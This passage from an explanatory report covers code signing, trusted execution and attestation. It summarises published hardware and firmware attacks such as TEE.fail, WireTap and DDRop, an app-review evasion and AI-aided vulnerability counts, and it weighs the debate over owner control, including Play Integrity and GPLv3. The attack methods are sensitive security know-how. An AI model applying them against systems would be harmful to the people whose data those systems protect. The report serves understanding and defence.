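In *Jekyll on iOS* (2013), Wang, Lu and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described using these techniques to test Apple's app review. They wrote a simple news reader and deliberately gave it a memory bug. They also scattered through it the pieces of code that an attack would need, without any path connecting them. Apple's reviewers saw a working news app, approved it and signed it.

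The researchers installed the app on their own devices and withdrew it from the store. They then sent it data that triggered the bug and linked the hidden pieces together. This let the app post tweets, take photos, send email and text messages and read the device's identity number without the user's knowledge. It could also attack other apps and exploit flaws in the kernel. Apple said it had changed iOS in response.

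A more careful review might have found that particular bug. But Cohen's compiler example applies here too, because what a program does can depend on input that reviewers never see. To prevent such attacks, reviewers would have to find every exploitable bug in every app, including bugs that a developer had disguised as honest mistakes.

Developers who want to deceive reviewers usually have easier options. In 2024 the news site 9to5Mac found pirate streaming apps in Apple's store that checked the user's location and showed anyone near Apple's offices something harmless.

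Apple's sandbox limited the damage from the Jekyll app. Most of what the app did relied on functions that iOS then let apps use without asking for permission. Requiring permission for the camera or for messages restricts a hijacked app as much as a legitimate one, regardless of its signature.

### More than 100,000 flaws in 2026

By mid-November 2026, the organisations that catalogue software flaws had recorded more than 100,000 that year. The security company VulnCheck said this was more than twice the total for 2025, and that researchers had found most of the flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). Many of the flaws were in programs that would be allowed to run under a policy of accepting only signed software.

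Attackers have exploited only a small proportion of published flaws. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws that VulnCheck first saw attackers exploit in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that period. If that ratio held for the whole 100,000, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of them. The ratio only approximates the chance that a new flaw will be exploited, because some of the 495 had been public for years and attackers will exploit some of this year's flaws later.

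The ratio of exploited to published flaws fell to 2.7% in late 2023 because published flaws rose by 45% on the previous six months, while exploited ones rose by only 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much the same number as in earlier periods. The median delay between publication and exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

Google's figures are less reassuring. Greig reported in September that its researchers had counted 141 flaws both published and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025. The researchers thought attackers were using AI to compare programs before and after an update, work out what it had fixed and attack people who had not yet installed it. Google's total is lower than VulnCheck's partly because Google left out older flaws.

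AI also seems to find a serious kind of flaw. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that half of the flaws AI discovered could let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. So far, attackers have not exploited AI-discovered flaws noticeably more often than others. Garrity found confirmed exploitation of 14 out of 1,061 flaws credited to AI, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws.

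A third of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's count were in systems for managing websites, many of them in WordPress add-ons, which are scripts written in PHP. A server that enforced signatures on programs would check the PHP interpreter but not the scripts it runs, so the flawed add-on would still run, along with any script an intruder managed to upload.

### Where a stricter policy would help

Tighter rules could help most against old, flawed programs. An organisation that approves a publisher normally accepts everything that publisher has ever signed, but it can instead set a minimum version or list individual hashes. A company whose PCs run only Windows can remove Microsoft's certificate for other companies' bootloaders, which would have blocked all eleven shims before anyone discovered them. Microsoft already requires this as the default on "Secured-core" PCs. Windows' 2026 driver rule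 blocks many old drivers in the same way, although a driver can pass Microsoft's malware scan and compatibility tests and still have a flaw.

Which interpreters a system can block depends on how much inconvenience its users will accept. A cash machine can run without PowerShell, but an office can't easily give up web browsers and spreadsheets, which also run scripts.

Signing rules cannot stop an attacker from hijacking an approved program, but a shorter allowlist gives the attacker fewer programs to try. If each approved program independently has a 1% chance of being exploited in a given year, a machine with 20 programs has an 18% chance of at least one successful attack, and a machine with 500 has a 99% chance. In practice, the risk varies widely between programs, and a browser that opens pages from strangers is far riskier than a calculator.

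Strict signing also makes a hijack less useful, because the intruder has to break in again after a restart, as on Catuogno and Visconti's modified kernel. This is one reason iPhone spyware often disappears when the phone restarts. Together with the sandbox and memory protections, strict signing has made attacks on iPhones very expensive. In October 2025 Apple raised its top reward to $2 million for a set of flaws that could do what such spyware does. A fraudulent Windows certificate, by comparison, costs a few hundred dollars. If AI keeps making flaws easier to find, breaking into an iPhone could become much cheaper even if signatures work as well as they do now.

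## How have trusted execution and attestation been broken?

Anyone who relies on an attestation depends on the signing key staying inside the hardware. Suppose a thousand hospitals send patient records to cloud servers after checking each server's attestation report. An attacker who breaks into one server can read the records on it, but one who extracts its attestation key can write a report for software that never ran in protected hardware, sign it on an ordinary PC and present it to any of the hospitals. The signature is valid, so a hospital that checks only the report will send its records to the attacker. This can continue until the manufacturer revokes the key's certificate, and the manufacturer may not discover the theft for a long time because copying a key leaves no trace.

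### Three attacks on memory in 2025

In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's processor and one of its memory modules.

The interposer receives only encrypted data, but server processors use deterministic encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value. Suppose a program stores a test result at one address, where "positive" encrypts to 7c and "negative" to e1. An observer can't decrypt either value, but once they learn that 7c means "positive", they can read every later result at that address. A program that signs messages handles its secret key in small pieces with few possible values, so an observer can recover the key in a similar way.

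Intel's older consumer processors encrypted memory differently with every write. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), Intel dropped this on servers to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte.

| Attack | Processors | Memory | Equipment cost | Physical access | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel with SGX; AMD with SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 | Brief access to the motherboard | Extracted protected data |
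| WireTap | Intel with SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | Extracted an Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel with SGX or TDX; AMD with SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | About 15 minutes | Extracted an Intel attestation key, and other signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

All three also require control of the server's operating system. The times in the table come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by a developer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that relies on TEEs. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quoted a report that gave a time of only three minutes for TEE.fail.

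Battering RAM interferes with memory as well as observing it. Its interposer makes two addresses point to the same memory location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address the processor isn't guarding. The same team did this in 2024 by making a memory module misreport its size, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. The new device behaves normally while the server starts and changes the addresses afterwards, so checks at startup don't detect it. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the team works, pointed out that the weakness is in the hardware design and therefore hard to fix.

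WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment for this at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. The Intel key they extracted certifies other keys, so they could create as many attestation keys as they liked. One of their forged TDX reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. AMD keeps its attestation key inside the security processor and out of main memory, so on AMD systems TEE.fail obtained only the keys of a program running in the virtual machine.

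TEE.fail also defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation without breaking the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the Intel report that has to accompany NVIDIA's and paired it with a genuine, accurate NVIDIA report about a GPU in a different computer. The two reports passed verification, even though that GPU wasn't running their workloads, which included a chat interface for a language model and had no TEE protection.

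One compromised machine can compromise all of Secret, a blockchain network that promises to keep transactions private, because every computer that helps run the network holds the same master key inside an SGX enclave. The WireTap researchers joined Secret's test network with a forged attestation and received the secret value from which its keys derive. Chuang and colleagues obtained the master key without a forged attestation, using a private key they read from one computer's memory.

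### DDRop

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues described a fourth interposer attack in *DDRop*. The parts for their device cost $159, excluding development and assembly, and it takes minutes to install. It runs at the full speed of DDR5 memory, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which a data centre might notice.

DDRop exploits a different weakness in server memory encryption. The processor can decrypt what it reads but can't tell whether the data is current. If the processor writes "access denied" over "access allowed" and the attacker's device discards that write, the processor later reads the old "access allowed", which still decrypts correctly.

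On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues discarded writes that should have cleared the table controlling which memory a virtual machine can reach. They could then put any backdoor in their own virtual machine and change its stored measurement to match that of a trusted one. The processor signed a valid report containing the false measurement, so they did not need to steal a key. This worked even in TDX's optional mode with stronger integrity checks. In the default mode, they could also read another customer's virtual machine and then restore its memory, leaving its attestation unchanged.

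They showed that DDRop can interfere with AMD's protected virtual machines too, but they demonstrated the forged attestation only on Intel's.

### Attacks through software

A cloud provider's administrator, or an intruder with the same powers, may be able to attack trusted execution without physical access to the server. In February 2025, Google researchers and AMD disclosed a flaw in how AMD processors check updates to microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out some instructions. The processor should accept only updates signed by AMD. Part of the check used a hash function that is secure only if its key is secret, but AMD had used an example key from a public NIST document. Anyone who recognised the key could create different data with the same hash and get their own microcode accepted, much as Flame's makers exploited MD5. The researchers demonstrated this with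 an update that made the processor's random number generator always return 4.

An attacker who controls the microcode can undermine everything the processor protects, including SEV-SNP. AMD could fix this flaw with an update, but it can't fix deterministic encryption that way. AMD's attestation reports include the microcode version, so a relying party can refuse machines that lack the fix.

That remedy depends on machines being unable to misreport their firmware version. AMD's design starts from a secret seed in each chip and hashes it more times for older firmware. If version 9 receives the result after one hash, version 7 receives it after three. Version 9 can hash its value twice more to get version 7's, but version 7 can't reverse the hashes to get version 9's. An attacker who takes over old firmware should therefore be unable to sign as newer firmware.

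In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the original seed from Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, using only software. With the seed, an attacker can calculate the key for every version and claim to have any update, including the microcode fix. The attack begins with a flaw in startup code that AMD built permanently into the chip.

AMD replied that it saw no need to act, because the attack depends on a flaw it had disclosed earlier. This is a weak answer, since AMD designed the versioned keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not compromise newer versions. However, each chip has its own seed, so an attacker has to repeat the extraction on every chip, and a relying party can limit the damage further by refusing Milan processors altogether.

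Newer attacks on AMD don't need the seed. *Mior* (2026) describes how an attacker can redirect the security processor's writes during startup to a device they control. The startup checks pass, but the table that records which virtual machine owns each page is never set up in memory. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change protected virtual machines or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes a separate attack that recovers data left in the processor's cache, including data from protected virtual machines.

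### When another machine answers

A genuine attestation report may still come from the wrong machine. For example, a compromised laptop can forward a clean laptop's report to a bank. The usual defence is to tie the report to the connection's key, but the bank still can't tell which machine the attested software is running on or who has physical access to it.

If an attacker diverts a hospital's connection to their own server fitted with an interposer, the server can run the software the hospital expects and send a valid report while the attacker reads its memory. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden into attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that protects web connections. The researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none prevented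 a relay attack in which the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. Affected systems included the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp data privately.

Knowing who runs a server would help, but not every cloud report identifies the provider. The Ritual developer noted that Google published the firmware for its TDX virtual machines but did not sign a statement that a particular processor was in its data centres. Anyone could run the same firmware on a server at home and get a report that looked the same. Microsoft's reports identified its cloud, but they mainly measured Microsoft's own software layer, not the customer's.

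As a remedy, Sakurai (2026) proposed in *TEE Anchor* that the organisation running a machine sign a certificate for the processor's unique identifier. The relying party then compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the attestation. If an attacker forges an attestation with a key stolen from another machine, the identifiers won't match, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the stolen key to the chip it came from. The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel processors. The organisation can also revoke its certificate when it sells the machine or discovers tampering, without waiting for the manufacturer.

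Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD lets registered cloud providers sign reports with a key that identifies the provider. An earlier proposal, *Proof of Cloud* (2025), ties a virtual machine's report to a TPM in the cloud provider's infrastructure, but according to Sakurai the TPM's signature alone takes 300 to 550 milliseconds.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) addresses a narrower version of the problem, in which one program on a machine requests a report and another program produces it. Each program derives a key from the hardware, and the keys match only if both are on the same machine, so a request forwarded to another machine fails. The match shows that the report came from the right machine, but not that the machine's owner is honest.

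### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD do not regard the interposer attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such attacks are out of scope, meaning that it never promised to stop them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that, for the same reason, the company "does not plan to provide mitigations", and cites an earlier technical paper that set out this limit.

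There is a reasonable case for this position. Stronger encryption slows a server down and has to cover terabytes of memory. An outsider would have to get past the guards and access controls of a large data centre, install a device in a running server and control its software as well. The technology still defends against threats that don't involve opening the case, such as malware in the hypervisor or a curious administrator. Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, argued that no security layer is bulletproof and that the realistic aim is to make it too expensive to force a provider to hand over customers' data.

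Critics reply that the companies' threat models exclude the people customers are worried about. Cloud providers sell confidential computing as protection from the provider itself, which has physical access to the hardware. Schneier wrote that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". De Meulemeester and colleagues wrote that their device could be installed by insiders with access to server racks, through tampering during delivery or through access compelled by law enforcement, none of which requires an outsider to get past the guards.

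The critics are right about what customers have been led to expect, even though the manufacturers published the limits. Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use TEEs specifically to avoid trusting the operator, while server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security. A software update won't resolve the dispute, because Intel has said microcode can't change how its processors encrypt memory. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will replace SGX with TDX, but TEE.fail and DDRop work against TDX too.

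### Who holds the hardware

Attestation is still useful in a data centre that the customer trusts. Physical attacks there require an insider or someone who tampers with a delivery, so software attacks are more likely. Customers can reduce the risk of software attacks by requiring current firmware and microcode, avoiding processor generations whose keys are known to have been extracted, and checking that the provider has vouched for the particular machine. They still have to trust the provider to control who can open its servers.

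A valid attestation report from a stranger's server is poor evidence that data will remain secret there, because the owner has as much time as they like to attack it, using equipment that costs less than the server. A customer can guard against false results by giving the same job to several operators and comparing their answers, but each additional operator is another who might leak the data. If five operators each have an independent 10% chance of being dishonest, the chance that all five are dishonest, and so could agree on a false answer, is 1 in 100,000, but there is a 41% chance that at least one is dishonest and could leak the data.

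Physical security at a data centre doesn't help when the adversary owns the device, as with a gamer who wants to cheat or a company evading limits on its AI chips. Beyond server memory, Shen and Qin recount that researchers have used precisely timed voltage changes to make AMD's security processor accept unauthorised firmware, and that similar techniques have compromised TPMs built into consumer processors. An owner who extracted a TPM's attestation key could send a bank or a game a false report of a clean startup.

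Most owners lack the skill or patience to extract an attestation key, so attestation can still deter casual cheating. A game company can also ban a key if thousands of players suddenly share it. A player who extracts a key and keeps it private would be much harder to catch.

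## What does the owner of a computer lose?

Whoever controls the list of accepted keys decides what a machine may run. On an office laptop that is usually the employer, who also owns the laptop. On an iPhone it is Apple, and the phone's owner can't add their own key. The main objection to signed-only policies is that they can take control away from owners. Richard Stallman and Ross Anderson, two of the best-known critics, made this objection in 2002, five years before the iPhone.

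### The critics

The computer industry was planning to give every PC a chip with keys that its owner couldn't read. In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement on the view that users should be able to study and change the programs they run, called this "treacherous computing". He warned that software companies could use the keys to control which programs ran and which files each program could open. The programs would download new rules over the internet, so a company could change the terms once people depended on its software.

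Stallman contrasted this with GPG, a free encryption program that gives anyone who decrypts a message an ordinary copy to keep or forward. A program built on the new chips could show the message on screen but block copying. An employee whose boss emailed an order to shred audit documents could read it but couldn't pass it to a reporter, and the email might delete itself before anyone investigated.

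Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, was more interested in who would profit. *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003) gives the example of a law firm that wants to replace Microsoft Office with a free alternative. The firm has to install the new software, retrain its staff and convert its files. If a thousand clients have sent it documents that only approved software can decrypt, it also needs each client's permission. The firm will probably stay with Microsoft, which can then raise its prices. If leaving would cost a customer £20,000, a supplier can charge up to about £20,000 more than its rivals before the customer leaves, so the supplier profits from anything that makes leaving harder.

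Anderson also warned of remote censorship. A system that lets a record company disable pirated songs on other people's computers can also disable any other file. He expected the police to use it first against child abuse images, then litigants to use it in libel cases, and eventually dictators to use it against dissidents. A secret police force could punish the author of a leaflet by deleting everything she had ever written on the system, including her tax return.

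In *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011), the science fiction writer and campaigner Cory Doctorow explained why such restrictions are hard to confine to one purpose. A government can ban hands-free phones in cars, and a car without one is still a car. But nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes. He concluded that a supposedly limited device, such as a games console, is a complete computer "with spyware on it out of the box". One of his examples was software that Sony had put on six million music CDs. It secretly installed itself, stopped people copying the music and hid its own presence.

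The comparison with spyware fits Sony's CDs better than it fits an iPhone. An iPhone openly blocks unsigned programs, and checking a signature doesn't require surveillance of the owner. More broadly, Doctorow argued that other industries would have stronger reasons than the music business to want such controls. With one kind of radio, a change of software can turn a baby monitor into a transmitter that interferes with air traffic control, and the American regulator had already asked whether such radios should contain trusted computing hardware. Doctorow admitted that some future programs would alarm him too, but he thought banning them would fail.

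Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, was concerned about what society as a whole would lose. He called a technology "generative" if people its makers have never heard of can build unexpected things on it without permission. In an interview with Chang, he gave the Apple II, a home computer from 1977, as a perfect example. People who never write a program still benefit, because they use what others have built. Zittrain accepted that a single locked-down device does little harm, but thought the total loss would be enormous if most people moved to such devices. The makers of locked-down devices can also change them after sale, sometimes on someone else's orders. Zittrain cited car navigation systems that suppliers had reconfigured, at the demand of the police, to eavesdrop on the people in the car.

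Unlike Stallman, Zittrain (2006) thought that users themselves might choose to give up open machines. *The Generative Internet* argued that the openness that encourages innovation also lets in malware, and that frightened consumers would start to prefer stability.

### The defenders

Anderson published the first version of his FAQ, *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions*, in June 2002. In October David Safford, a researcher at IBM, replied in a personal capacity with *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002). He argued that the critics had confused three separate things: the industry alliance's security chip (an early TPM), Palladium (a security system that Microsoft was planning for Windows), and digital rights management, or DRM (technical restrictions on copying music and films). Safford defended only the chip, and thought DRM was stupid.

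The chip could not control what ran on a PC, because it only responded to requests from software. It generated the owner's private keys internally, so a virus couldn't steal them, and it could protect encrypted files from an altered system, much as BitLocker does now. Owners could turn it off, and on IBM's machines they could unplug it. It was a bad choice for DRM, which treats the owner as the adversary, because it was poorly protected against someone with physical access to the PC. Safford argued that condemning the chip because DRM might use it was like condemning encryption because terrorists might use it.

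IBM's laboratory backed this up by releasing its open-source Linux drivers for the chip, as LinuxDevices' *IBM explains Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) security chip* (2003) reported. Safford was right about what the chip did. In 2003 Anderson also described it as passive, although he presented this as a change in the design.

But part of Safford's defence depended on IBM's practice at the time. He pointed out that IBM had never recorded the keys needed to prove to outsiders that a chip was genuine, because no customers had asked it to. TPM makers now routinely certify such keys, and remote attestation depends on that certification. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2003), an American digital rights group, took a position between the two. It accepted that trusted computing would make users safer, but objected that it would also let others enforce policies against a computer's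 owner.

A broader defence is that most people can't judge software and do better if someone competent decides for them, as with medicines. Suppose two people each come across 500 unfamiliar programs over several years. One of the programs is malicious and would cost its victim €1,000. A company that vets software has a 90% chance of catching it but also wrongly blocks ten harmless programs.

| Invented example | Novice | Expert |
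|---|---|---|
| Chance of running the malicious program without vetting | 100% | 10% |
| Average loss that vetting prevents | €900 | €90 |
| Value of each harmless program blocked | €5 | €20 |
| Total value of the ten blocked programs | €50 | €200 |
| Overall effect of vetting | €850 better off | €110 worse off |

Experts lose more from each mistake because specialised tools are more useful to them and more likely to look suspicious. There are far more novices than experts, so a rule that applies to everyone could easily do more good than harm. That doesn't mean experts should have to accept it, or that the company will always act in novices' interests, since a company that also sells software has a reason to block its competitors.

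Scams raise a harder problem for those who want owners to have the final say. In a typical case, a caller pretends to be from the victim's bank, says their account is under attack and tells them to install a "security app". The caller then stays on the line and talks them through every warning. The victim owns the phone and has chosen to install the app, so a phone that installs whatever its owner approves will install the scammer's app too. A phone that can't install the app protects them. Google's figures on financial fraud suggest this protection could matter a great deal to the people scammers target.

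Restrictions on owners can also protect other people. Anderson himself quoted an example from Roger Needham, who ran Microsoft's research in Europe: car owners shouldn't be able to turn back the odometer before selling the car. Online games are similar, since a player who alters the game spoils it for the others.

### Refusing service

People who dislike a signed-only policy can sometimes turn it off or buy a machine without one. Attestation is harder to avoid. Web browsers have always been able to misreport what they are, and people use this to get into sites that would otherwise block them. Stallman considered this ability to disguise a machine essential, and described remote attestation as a plan to force computers to report truthfully to companies.

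A bank can reasonably reply that it is entitled to set conditions because it may have to refund stolen money. Customers can move to another bank if only one sets conditions, but if every bank relies on the same company's judgement of which systems are acceptable, that company effectively licenses operating systems.

In May 2023 Google engineers proposed bringing attestation to the web. Under Web Environment Integrity, a website would ask the browser for a token. An attester, normally part of the operating system, would check the device and sign the token, and the website would decide how to treat the visitor. Wiser (2023), in *Intent to Prototype*, said sites needed a way to detect fraud, such as bots that buy up concert tickets before real customers can. Sites already try to detect bots by collecting details of each visitor's device, which also lets them track people. 9to5Google listed other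 uses, including detecting password guessing and cheating in web games.

Users with modified phones objected that sites would lock them out. Wiser shared this concern and suggested a "holdback", in which the browser would withhold some of the tokens. Suppose a shop has a million visitors with approved devices and the browser withholds tokens from 10% of them. If the shop turned away everyone without a token, it would lose 100,000 of these visitors. To keep them, it would have to admit people without tokens, including those with modified phones.

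But a bot could do the same, because it would look just like one of the 100,000. Wiser acknowledged that bad actors could hide in the holdback, and that anti-fraud companies had said it would make the tokens less useful. A bigger holdback would protect more of the unusual devices but let more bots through.

Rick Byers, another engineer in the discussion, asked what the proposal would mean for someone building a new browser. Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, urged Google to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it would shut out legitimate uses such as accessibility tools, but attackers would find ways round it. EFF's *WEI?* predicted that some sites would block anyone without an approved operating system and browser.

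In September 2023 Philipp Pfeiffenberger of Google told a meeting of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, that the holdback had not gone far enough. He said that neither browsers nor users had an incentive to maintain it, and that Google was no longer exploring the idea for the web, according to the minutes, *Fighting Fraud without Fingerprinting* (2023). In November, Google's *Increasing trust for embedded media* (2023) confirmed the withdrawal and announced a much narrower version for video and audio players inside Android apps.

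Apple had already introduced something similar in 2022. Its devices can give websites Private Access Tokens, which help show that a visitor isn't a bot. Mozilla (2026), the maker of Firefox, praised these tokens for not letting sites link a person's visits, but objected that they depend on the manufacturer controlling the device. If most sites demanded them, access to the web would require expensive hardware from a few companies.

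Mozilla instead proposed limiting how much each visitor can do. A company that sells subscriptions, for example, could vouch for its customers, because an attacker would have to pay for every false identity. Cryptography would prevent the website from learning which company had vouched for a visitor. The design is unfinished, and it addresses only abuse that depends on large numbers. A bank couldn't use it to find out whether a customer's phone was infected. In the same month, Sneddon (2026) reported in *Firefox for Android adding Google Integrity checks* that Mozilla was adding support for Google's attestation service to its Android browser.

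### Play Integrity and other versions of Android

That service, Play Integrity, already does for Android apps much of what Google had proposed for websites. Apps can use it to check that they are unmodified, were installed by Google Play and are running on an Android device certified by Google. Play Integrity replaced SafetyNet, which Google shut down in January 2025, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026).

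Elliott and Lynch (2025), both product managers at Google, reported in *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* that apps using Play Integrity features had 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. The figure suggests the service is useful, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from Play Integrity, because developers who adopt it may also take more care over security in other ways.

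Play Integrity causes trouble for people who use other versions of Android, such as GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused system based on Android's open-source code. In October 2026 an update to the Dutch ASN Bank app began to block some GrapheneOS users from paying with Wero, a European payment service. *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, collected users' reports that the app still opened and showed their accounts. Wero's operator expects it to replace iDEAL, a common way to pay online in the Netherlands, by the end of 2027.

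The article's Chinese edition, *荷蘭 ASN Bank 的 Wero 付款與 Play Integrity 檢查* (2026), explains the likely reason. Play Integrity has several levels:

- **Basic integrity** allows an unlocked bootloader and a device that Google hasn't certified. GrapheneOS passes.
- **Device integrity** requires a certified device. From Android 13 onwards, the hardware must also prove that the bootloader is locked and that the phone has loaded a certified manufacturer's system. GrapheneOS fails, because Google hasn't certified it.

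Device integrity therefore depends on certification, which is not the same as security. A certified phone can pass after years without a security update, while an up-to-date GrapheneOS phone with a locked bootloader can't. GrapheneOS made a similar complaint about the finance company Revolut in August, claiming that it was shutting out GrapheneOS users on security grounds while its app still supported Android 9, released in 2018 (Horne, 2026, *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut*).

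Wero's operator defended its use of Play Integrity in a letter that a customer posted online, saying that Android's hardware attestation can prove where a key came from but can't show that the app and operating system are intact. This is only partly right, because hardware attestation also reports whether the bootloader is locked and which key signed the operating system. A bank could therefore add GrapheneOS's key to its list of accepted systems. The bank would then have to decide which systems to accept and keep the list up to date, which Google does for apps that use Play Integrity.

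Most apps still work. In a reply to mcc in *it might actually be over*, GrapheneOS estimated that about 10% of banking apps block its system, and said that several banks, including Swissquote, had recently begun to allow it. If each bank's app independently had a 10% chance of blocking the system, a customer of three banks would have a 27% chance of losing at least one app.

Google Wallet also blocks contactless payments on GrapheneOS. Keverenge (2026) reported in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* that other payment apps work in Europe, Australia, Japan and Latin America, but that there are few in North America, where about 35% of GrapheneOS users live. The checks are spreading beyond payments. Faisal (2026) reported in *Google's Play Integrity Is Locking Privacy-Focused Android Users Out of Cars* that Volkswagen's app for its connected cars now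 requires a high level of Play Integrity.

### Games and apps on PCs

On PCs, the programs that won't run on some owners' machines have so far been mainly games. Battlefield 6 requires Secure Boot, so people who turned it off to run Linux alongside Windows can't play. According to TechSpot, developers have had to build such checks themselves until now. Windows baseline protection, which combines the status of eight protections into one result, will make these checks much easier for any app.

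Baseline protection is less restrictive than Play Integrity in one respect, because most owners can pass by turning the protections back on, and Windows helps them do it. But a PC running only Linux can't produce the Windows result. If a bank's website required it, Linux users would be in much the same position as GrapheneOS users are now.

### How the early predictions turned out

Anderson and Stallman mostly wrote about what could happen, not what would. Their main warnings turned out very differently on PCs and phones:

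| Warning | PCs in 2026 | Phones in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owners won't be able to install a free operating system | False of ordinary PCs | True of iPhones and many Android phones |
| Paying online by card will be difficult without an approved system | False | False in web shops, but partly true of payment apps |
| Turning the restrictions off will cost too much to be practical | False for most people, though some games refuse to run | True for people who depend on an app that refuses |
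| People will be able to change free software, but services will reject the changed version | Rare | True of some Android apps |
| Rival programs won't be able to open Office documents | Mostly false | Mostly false |

Anderson's dates were much too early. He thought that turning off trusted computing might be intolerable by 2008, but hardly any program for home PCs used it then. PCs varied too much for a film company or a bank to know which measurements to accept, and they had to keep running old programs. Businesses also wanted to install Linux. By 2015 Stallman called the TPM "a total failure" for enforcing DRM and no longer considered it dangerous.

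Phones had none of these obstacles. Apple designed both the hardware and the operating system, and had no old programs to support. Android had many manufacturers, but most accepted Google's certification to get its apps. In 2022 Stallman added that the threat had become "terrifyingly real", citing SafetyNet and the bank apps that wouldn't run on GrapheneOS.

Anderson's most accurate prediction was about free software. In 2003 he wrote that people would still be able to modify a certified version of Linux, but that their modified version wouldn't get the certificate it needed to work with everything else. Safford had dismissed an earlier version of this prediction as "pure invention", which was fair as far as IBM's chip was concerned. But GrapheneOS is now in almost exactly this position, and Google issues the certificates.

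Document lock-in largely did not happen. Companies can restrict who opens a file, but most Office documents remain readable in other programs. Microsoft's newer file formats became an international standard in 2008, partly because governments wanted documents that didn't depend on one supplier.

Remote deletion has happened, but on a smaller scale than Anderson feared, and no system has appeared that deletes a banned document from every computer in the world. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindles because the seller didn't have the rights to it. Stallman had used the same novel seven years earlier to describe what trusted computing would allow. Amazon didn't need attestation to delete the copies, because it already controlled the Kindle's software and its customers' accounts.

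Anderson was also right that people would rent software and music instead of buying them. Here too, companies mostly relied on online accounts. Music shops had largely dropped copy protection from downloads by 2009, and subscription services later replaced much of the download business.

Fears that governments would use this technology to control PCs have mostly not come true. Stallman warned of an American bill that would have made such technology compulsory, but it failed. In 2011 Doctorow reported human rights activists' concern that repressive governments would withhold Secure Boot signatures from operating systems without surveillance features. No such case is publicly known, and most PC owners can still turn Secure Boot off.

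Zittrain correctly predicted a large move to devices that their makers control, but fear of malware was probably not the main cause. People bought smartphones because they were useful, and many kept an open PC as well. The worst malware outbreaks, such as WannaCry in 2017, did not drive people away from PCs either. Zittrain's contrast between open and controlled machines also doesn't capture Apple's App Store well. The store let outsiders build millions of programs for a locked-down device, although Apple can reject any of them.

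Android owners may lose some of their freedom to choose an operating system. Rudra (2026), in *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives*, reported in November that GrapheneOS expects Google to start locking the bootloaders of its Pixel phones, which would prevent owners from installing another system. GrapheneOS is in an open dispute with Google, so its forecast should be read with some caution, but the project has long depended on Pixels.

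## What happens to open-source software?

GrapheneOS can exist because Android's open-source licence lets anyone change the code and distribute the result. Every open-source licence grants that right, but a signed-only policy can make it useless. Suppose a customer fixes one line of an open-source photo editor and recompiles it. The new program has a different hash, so it needs a new signature, which only the publisher can make. Without that signature, the customer's computer won't run the corrected editor, even though the customer has the legal right to run it.

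The effect on open-source software depends on whether a machine's owner can turn off the signature check or add their own key. If they can do either, running a changed program takes only a few extra minutes. Otherwise, the licence lets them read the source code, but they can't run a changed version on that machine.

### TiVo and version 3 of the GPL

TiVo began selling digital video recorders in 1999. They ran Linux, whose licence, version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who distributes the program to make the source code available too. TiVo did this, but its later recorders checked the software's signature at startup and would not run a kernel that anyone else had changed. Owners could read and modify TiVo's version of Linux but could not run their modified version on their own recorders. Stallman called this "tivoization".

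The Free Software Foundation published version 3 of the GPL in June 2007, partly to prevent manufacturers from blocking modified versions of free software on their devices. A company that sells a consumer product containing GPLv3 software must provide "installation information", which means the methods, keys or other details an owner needs to install and run a modified version on that product. This information must be sufficient to ensure that the product doesn't block the software merely because someone modified it.

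The company doesn't have to publish its own signing key. It can let owners add a key or switch the check off instead. The clause also has several limits:

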